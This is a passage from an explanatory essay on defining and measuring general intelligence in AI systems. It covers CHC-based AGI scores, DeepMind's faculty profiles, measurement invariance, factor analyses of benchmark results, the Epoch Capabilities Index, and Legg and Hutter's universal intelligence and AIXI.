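Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although one of the model's ten scores is zero, which would normally make the mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks before calculating the mean. If the replacement were a million times smaller, the geometric mean would be 4%. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

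The coherence score is very sensitive to the memory result, however. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%, but applying the formula shows that its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%. Most of the difference between GPT-5's two totals therefore comes from its zero for memory storage, which depends on the decision to switch tools off.

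Fourati defends the stricter measure by comparing a mind to an engineered system, which can be only as good as its weakest part. Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel visual puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

The comparison with an engine also gives implausible results for people. A deaf scholar who scored zero for auditory processing and full marks for the other nine abilities would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a coherence score of about 38%. Few people would conclude that the scholar lacks general intelligence. Whether a missing ability rules out general intelligence depends on which ability it is and what can replace it, and a formula that treats all ten alike can't account for this.

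### Google DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by not calculating a total score. Their framework, published in March 2026, includes eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. It also includes two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which require several of the basic ones at once.

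They propose to measure these in three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and have an independent auditor.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

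The result is a profile of ten percentiles. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. The second claim holds for each faculty separately, but the people the system outscores at reasoning may not be the ones it outscores at social cognition. If human scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be below the median on all ten, and only about one in eleven would be above it on all ten. Most educated adults would therefore have a "significant weakness" in at least one faculty.

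This is still a plan, since the paper profiles only hypothetical systems and several faculties don't yet have good tests. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The two lists of ten cover much of the same ground but divide it differently:

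| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nearest equivalent in Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Memory, reasoning and problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, executive functions and social cognition |
| Working memory, long-term storage and retrieval | Memory and learning |
| Visual and auditory processing | Perception and generation |
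| Speed | None; measured separately |

Three of the ten abilities on the CHC-based list are about memory. Burnell and colleagues list only one memory faculty, because the division between short-term and long-term memory describes human brains and may not apply to machines. They leave speed out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also treat attention and metacognition as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues test them only in passing, for example by checking whether a model invents facts.

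The lists also come from different kinds of evidence. The CHC abilities, like g, come only from differences between people. Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Their list therefore includes basic skills, such as detecting motion or learning that two events go together, that hardly vary among healthy adults but that a machine might well lack. However, it has less statistical support as a set of ten distinct abilities, and they present it as a starting point.

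### Does the same test measure the same thing?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a human test can produce a score for a language model without measuring what it measures in people. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate test questions using samples of a particular human population, which does not include language models.

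The technical term for what could go wrong is a failure of measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people or systems with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. If X is the score and ξ the ability, then

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores. In the simplest case, the score on a test item is x = α + λξ + ε, where α is the score to expect at zero ability, λ is the loading and ε is noise. Suppose that α is 10 and λ is 5 for people, but that α is 20 and λ is 1 for language models. A score of 20 then indicates an ability of 2 in a person and 0 in a model. To compare the average ability of two groups, researchers first have to show that both α and λ are the same in each, a condition called scalar invariance. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), such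 comparisons are uninterpretable without it.

A person who repeats a long list of digits has to hold them in mind and ignore distractions, abilities that also help with many other tasks. A language model has the digits in its context window the whole time, so it may be able to repeat them without those abilities. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which would be a very odd combination in a person.

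Most of the direct evidence comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Florian Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, such as being outgoing and being quiet. Their answers also did not group into the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people, even though a common reliability check gave good results. Average scores can hide these problems because the questionnaire scores opposite statements in reverse, so a model that always gives the same answer ends up near the middle of the scale, where most people are too.

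These failures may not carry over to tests of ability. A model can agree with every statement on a personality questionnaire, but that habit won't help it solve an equation. Still, a correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that leading reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 reached human-level accuracy in one evaluation but often relied on shortcut rules the test's designers hadn't intended. A model that relies on a shortcut may fail on puzzles where the shortcut doesn't work.

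Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that reasoning tests, which predict a person's results on many other tests, may not do so for AI, so they give all ten abilities equal weight. They treat a pattern puzzle as a direct measure of abstract reasoning, not as a sign of overall intelligence. Read this way, their score is a checklist of what a system can do, and a checklist doesn't need measurement invariance. But then 57% means only that GPT-5 passed about half the checks, with the ten abilities weighted equally. It gives no grounds for expecting success on tasks outside the list, and predicting such success is much of the reason for using human tests. Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both papers, so the two positions are presumably compatible if the score is read only as a checklist result.

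Sühr and colleagues think benchmarks are a good way to rank models against each other, at least when the models have trained on the same data, but they object to calling the result "intelligence".

Practice gives psychologists a further reason for caution. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perception and thought, and it defines artificial intelligence in a parallel way. In practice, this means testing with new, standardised tasks that have objectively correct answers. Because the goal must be novel, someone who solves a type of problem they have rehearsed for years shows expertise, and perhaps not much intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence at the time pointed to "artificial achievement and expertise" more than to artificial intelligence.

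That conclusion predates GPT-5, but the distinction helps interpret its scores. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities most like schoolwork, account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. On the other seven abilities, GPT-5 scored 28 out of 70 (40%) and GPT-4 scored 9 (13%), so the improvement did not come only from knowing more. Defenders of the full score can also argue that knowledge is part of what makes an educated adult capable, and that CHC theory includes it for that reason.

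### What falls outside human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This departs from the psychological model they use. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* compares their list with an earlier one by McGrew, whose 16 broad abilities include smell, touch, awareness of one's own movements, and physical coordination. Burnell and colleagues do include control of a body or robot, under generation. They mention that touch and smell would be useful for a system that cooks, for example, but their framework doesn't yet cover either sense in detail. Both schemes give little credit for practical skills such as making dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, which an educated adult can do.

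The omission of other languages and cultures is less deliberate. The examples in *A Definition of AGI* are in English, and many are American, including US history, the name of the US president and the next word of "White Christmas". A professor in Osaka who reads no English would lose points for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

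Motivation is missing from both frameworks. An examiner sets each task, and the test-taker only has to respond. The score does not depend on whether a system would notice an unassigned problem, decide it was worth solving and keep at it. Aguilera Briones points out that the psychometric definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. Burnell and colleagues treat what a system tends to do, including its willingness to take risks, as separate from what it can do. That separation is reasonable, but we would not expect much from an employee who had every ability on the list and never started anything without instructions.

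Finally, a test built from human abilities doesn't measure abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perceiving the world by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and they expect AI systems to develop other abilities that don't fit their framework. Hendrycks and colleagues also give no extra credit for superhuman skill at a human task, because they cap each ability at 10 points. A system that proved important new theorems would get the same 10 for mathematics as GPT-5. The weather model would get no points for its forecasts, even though no educated adult could match them.

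## Is there one general factor among AI models?

A population of AI models might have a general factor, g, though a single model can't. Researchers can look for one by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the mental tests, then analysing the scores in the same way. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), many leaderboards rest on the assumption that each benchmark measures a separate ability, unrelated to the others, which would mean there is no general factor.

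### One factor or three?

Early studies disagreed about whether there is one general factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, many of them variants of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the three explained 82% of the variance, but the largest explained only 33%. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

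Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing the models' names, which left 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning all correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They had expected to find four of CHC theory's broad abilities below the general factor, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

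These results conflict less than they seem. The three factors in the 2023 study correlated with one another at 0.22, 0.43 and 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them, as there is in CHC theory. The studies also used different tests. The language-modelling factor came mainly from four tasks that directly tested knowledge of patterns in text, and Ilić and Gignac had no such tasks. The *ADELE technical blog*, written by researchers who work on AI evaluation, attributes the conflict partly to overly narrow sets of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble a set of tests that covers most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI.

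Most later studies found one dominant factor. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, extracted one to find out whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything besides general capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzes ten widely used benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. David Krakauer studied how the factor changed over time in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

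| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 before chat training; 26 after | 12 | 78%; 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variance that tests share) |
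| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, as did Krakauer. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. It includes the variance specific to each test, so it gives higher figures than methods that exclude it, especially when there are few tests. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, the first component would capture 60% of the variance with five tests but 51% with 39.

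Krakauer's title refers to a possible decline in the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. The later period began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. The drop could also have occurred because newer models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. When every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are mostly noise and the correlations shrink.

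He also found that the correlations between five benchmarks averaged −0.24 after he removed the general component, and he took this as a sign of specialisation that the component had hidden. But removing the component makes a figure close to this nearly inevitable. The component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

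### Is the factor just computing power?

Models differ in size far more than people do. Ren and colleagues estimated the compute, or total arithmetic operations, used to train each model. Among models without chat training, the ranking by compute had a correlation of 0.965 with the ranking on the general component. The general factor might therefore reflect little more than the amount of compute used in training.

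Compute can make benchmark scores correlate in the same way that g would. If scores on two benchmarks each correlate with compute at 0.85 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, about the average that Ilić and Gignac found. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged four to fourteen together, the older ones would do better at everything, and a large "general factor" would mostly measure age. This is why psychologists compare children with others of the same age.

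Kearns tried the equivalent for models by removing the effect of size, measured by the number of parameters (weights). The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the overlap, but what remains is about as strong as the overlap between human mental tests. Kearns nevertheless considers the dominant factor a proxy for size. In the main alternative analysis, which included size explicitly, two large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But that analysis also rescaled the scores to account for their S-shaped rise with size. Rescaling alone gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the split seems to come from the rescaling rather than from including size.

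Parameter count is also only part of compute, since a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large model trained on little. Krakauer removed the effect of release date instead, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. This doesn't account for differences in compute between models released at the same time. None of these studies removed the effects of compute, release date and training data together, so they don't show how much of the factor would remain.

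Shared ancestry is a further problem. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, trained on overlapping collections of internet text. Ilić and Gignac got similar results whether they kept 591 models or 2,415, which is reassuring, but two models with quite different names can still be modified from the same original. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores on them. Krakauer points out that psychological testing has no real equivalent to this.

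A factor that followed compute perfectly could still be a general ability. More compute might improve one ability that helps with everything or many unrelated abilities at once, and the correlations would look the same either way.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise each model. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as based on nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI justifies using one scale by the correlations between benchmark scores, whose median is 0.79 within a category and still 0.68 across categories. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, it also warns that some of these correlations are inflated, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

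No model has taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. The index gets around this much as an examiner could compare two classes that sat different exams, provided that some pupils sat both. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale and fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its simplest form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

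where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Only the distances between models and benchmarks affect the predictions, and stretching all the distances makes no difference if the curves become correspondingly less steep. Epoch therefore has to fix two points by choice, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

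On this scale, Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162. Claude Fable 5's score is the highest of any model released by the end of July 2026. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 162 does not mean that a model is 8% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch AI calls a score on its own "an abstract number" and converts it back into expected benchmark scores. The same lead can produce different gaps on different benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 is five points ahead of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scores 157. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 138 and a steepness of 0.1, its lead would be five percentage points (92% against 87%), while on one with a difficulty of 163 and the same steepness,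 it would be about twelve (48% against 35%). Small leads also mean little, because the uncertainty is large enough that the 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, 159 to 166, includes the estimates for several rivals.

### What is left after the first component

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Only one other component stood out from random noise, and only barely. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work, but relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Epoch filled in many missing scores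 with estimates from similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models outstanding at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which suggests a contingent world too, though such training might also carry over to other tasks.

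A good test would be to give models an unusual task that no developer had trained for and see whether the general component predicts their scores. This is hard to do because, as Epoch notes, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

### From a shared factor to general intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai would use the term AGI for the positive correlations between models' test scores, however poorly the models perform, because psychologists find g among people of low ability as well as high. On that definition, AGI existed among the open models of early 2024, many of which failed most questions in school mathematics. Ilić and Gignac more cautiously called their factor "artificial general ability". They had no spatial tests, and they could not rule out that the models' scores reflected acquired knowledge more than intelligence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), another factor analysis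 of benchmarks, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

The factor also depends on which systems are in the sample. All these studies used language models, which developers build to handle many kinds of task. Suppose the sample instead contained a chess engine, a weather model and other specialist programs, each excellent at its own task and very poor at the rest. Scores on different tasks would then correlate negatively, and there would be no general factor.

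The choice of benchmarks matters just as much, because an ability that no benchmark tests can't affect the factor or the index. As with g, an ability in which models don't differ can't affect the factor either. The single factor in the 2026 analysis of ten benchmarks may reflect a general capability in the models, but it may also reflect similarities among the benchmarks, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* acknowledges.

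Some useful qualities have benchmarks but are nearly unrelated to the factor. Ren and colleagues tested whether chat models were right about as often as their stated confidence implied, so that answers given with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Models' scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.20 with their accuracy.

The factor also doesn't measure a model's absolute level. Ren and colleagues' scores ran from −7.56 to 4.85, with zero as the average of whichever models they included. The index is better because it predicts actual benchmark scores, but no point on it marks the level of an educated adult. It also doesn't show whether a model that gets a question right once would do so again.

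A single number also can't show a jagged profile, in which a model is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o have almost the same index, 130 and 129, but they are near opposite ends of the Claudiness component. Someone choosing a model to operate a computer would care about that difference.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure breadth directly instead of looking for a hidden trait. It defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and also adopts the difficulty-based measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. This approach avoids inferring a cause from correlations, and it can be applied to a single model rather than a population. But someone still has to decide which tasks belong in the distribution and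 how much each should count.

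## Is general intelligence the ability to achieve goals in many environments?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought that people, many animals and some machines had intelligence of various kinds and degrees. The word "computational" separates thinking from other things that help people get what they want, such as muscles or money. McCarthy thought there was "not yet" a solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to human intelligence.

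A definition based on goals has a clear advantage over the general factor because it applies to a single system and needs no population. But McCarthy didn't specify which goals and which parts of the world should count, or how much. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes every goal in every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to simpler environments.

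### From a sentence to a formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time, but it should change its guess if the results suggest that the coins are biased. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to work it out from the rewards, much as a dog does in training.

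The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, K(μ) measures how complex the environment is, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight.

The environments are all those whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They can include chance events, such as coin tosses. Legg and Hutter argue that this set is wide enough because every known law of physics is computable. A larger set would include environments that no computer could run as a test, and most of those would have no pattern for an agent to learn.

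When an agent's score is the sum of its rewards, which of two agents scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 per round, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing how much later rewards should count by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Rewards in such an environment must eventually shrink or stop. If they halve every round, an agent that earns nothing in the first five rounds has already missed 97% of the total, so the formula gives higher scores to agents that learn in few rounds.

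K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine, which you can think of as a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will produce them. An environment's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

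### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. The test's author marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

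Applying this principle well doesn't guarantee success. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. You get the note if you answer "Yes" and lose it if you answer "No". By the thirteenth note any sensible person would answer "Yes", but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by answering "No". The formula averages over many environments, so this kind of luck in a complicated environment hardly affects the score.

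*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Complexity is also different from difficulty, since a very complex environment can give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### AIXI and lesser agents

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible universal intelligence. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far. It gives each environment a probability based on how simple the environment is and how well it fits that experience. Then it works through all the possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. Legg and Hutter derived the formula for universal intelligence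 from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the formula.

The ranking of simpler agents is better evidence. An agent that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation should beat one that acts at random. But it will fail in an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", unless it also remembers its own last action. In another environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn a larger one on the way down. Climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting for the same two rounds, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. Each improvement in memory or planning raises the score, as one would hope.

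Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a system that would score badly on their measure. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail in almost every other environment. Even the simple agent that records past rewards would outscore it. Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until someone reprogrammed it.

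### One specialist on two machines

Deep Blue scores low partly because chess is complicated. A specialist in something simple can score much higher. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6. The specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns half the reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
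|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 6 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.25** | **0.164** |

The specialist wins although it can do only one thing, because A has about three quarters of the total weight. The full formula includes infinitely many environments, but a few can still have most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that roughly 16 of the simplest environments would have about 95% of it. They point out that a genius who was not very good at simple things would score badly.

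The result also depends on the reference machine. The programming language Lisp makes it easy to describe environments built from lists, for instance, while Prolog suits environments built from logical rules. Suppose another machine swaps the complexities of A and C. The specialist's environment now has a complexity of 6, so the specialist's score falls from 0.25 to about 0.016. The generalist still scores 0.164 because it earns the same reward in every environment. Neither agent has changed, but the generalist now scores about ten times as much as the specialist.

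### Bad priors

The choice of machine matters much less when the aim is only to measure complexity. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to a string's complexity. An extra 100 bits is negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. But in the formula for universal intelligence, complexity is an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

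Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small for very intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined what can happen if the choice of machine is unrestricted. A prior is the set of weights an agent has before any experience, and each reference machine gives AIXI a different prior.

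A measure on which AIXI fails is easy to construct. In one possible environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. With that machine's weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

AIXI can also fail because of its prior. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" prior, under which AIXI starts out almost certain that breaking some rule, such as "do nothing", will send it to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. AIXI never breaks the rule, so it never learns that this belief is false. In one version, it expects a reward of at most 0.091 from breaking the rule, so it obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the rule gets only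 a third of them right, AIXI will still follow the rule and do worse than random guessing.

An AIXI with one prior can score almost as low as possible on a measure that uses another. For any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it nearly the maximum score. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from taking any action.

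Researchers had also praised AIXI because no other agent could do at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every agent, however foolish, because for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment in which the first earns more reward than the second.

Pure prediction is much less vulnerable to a bad prior than choosing actions is. If a program only has to predict a computable sequence, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the program sees the correct answer after every guess. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a false belief about the actions it doesn't take can last forever.

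### Can a better machine solve the problem?

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and a defender of universal intelligence could exclude them, but it is difficult to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice from how easily machines can simulate one another, but proved that his method gave no answer. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard one, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. This could still allow the dogmatic machine in the example above, which needs only about four extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. The program an ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one can also be short, because its length depends largely on how complicated the rule is, and "do nothing" is very simple. Leike and Hutter also note that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

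AIXI could also explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. This helps the agent escape a bad prior, but the measure still depends just as much on the machine. Leike and Hutter also warn that one agent that explores in this way has to take actions it has good reason to think are extremely damaging or dangerous.

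A more promising reply is to choose the machine openly and for a reason. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggest that a complex machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as it is in life. Goertzel took a similar approach in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). His "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals, given chosen probabilities for different goals and environments. This approach makes more practical sense, since few people care how a system would perform in a universe where its first move decides everything. But the resulting measure is no longer universal, and people can disagree about the probabilities just as they disagree about which benchmarks to use.

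### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run forever, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish.

Hernández-Orallo had already built a test on similar ideas in the late 1990s. In his C-test, people continue letter sequences of known complexity, using a measure of complexity that takes running time into account. An easy example is a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 other researchers showed that a fairly simple, specialised program could score reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, which cast doubt on the C-test as well. The C-test also involves no actions,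 so it can't measure exploration or planning.

Legg and Veness tested agents on randomly generated environments. They generated random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for producing random values. Each program was an environment that read the agent's actions and returned observations and rewards. Short programs came up more often than long ones, so simpler environments automatically got more weight. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and ran every environment a second time with the rewards reversed so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

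Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples in most tests. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the ranking matched their expectations: random actions came last, simple learning programs were in the middle, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead with fewer rounds. Small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5, made no qualitative difference. This is reassuring, but these were all variants of one machine, and they describe their result as a single data point.

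The simplest environments made up a smaller share of Legg and Veness's sample than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate would suggest. Almost 40% of the environments came from programs of ten symbols or fewer, and many came from programs of 20 or more. But a needlessly long program can produce a simple environment, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they never know an environment's true complexity.

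Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for any animal or machine, at any level of intelligence and any speed. Many of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula are useless for such a test because nothing the agent does affects its rewards. In others, the interesting part is almost impossible to reach. If only one sequence of ten yes-or-no choices leads there, an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Their "anytime" test therefore uses only environments in which actions can always affect later rewards. It adjusts its difficulty to the test-taker, and the examiner can stop it at any point and get a score, which is more accurate the longer the test has run.

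### Twenty people against a simple program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of the test without the adaptive features. They gave the same test to 20 students and staff from a university department and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation.

The test had seven environments, each with three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells in repeating patterns, with Good leaving positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil leaving negative ones. The player had to work out which character was which and collect Good's rewards. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so a character's appearance didn't reveal whether it was Good or Evil. They took 350 steps in all, which the researchers expected to take about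 20 minutes. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and people earned 0.237, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both did worse in more complex environments; the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people. The comparison somewhat favoured Q-learning, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings to find the best one for environments of this kind.

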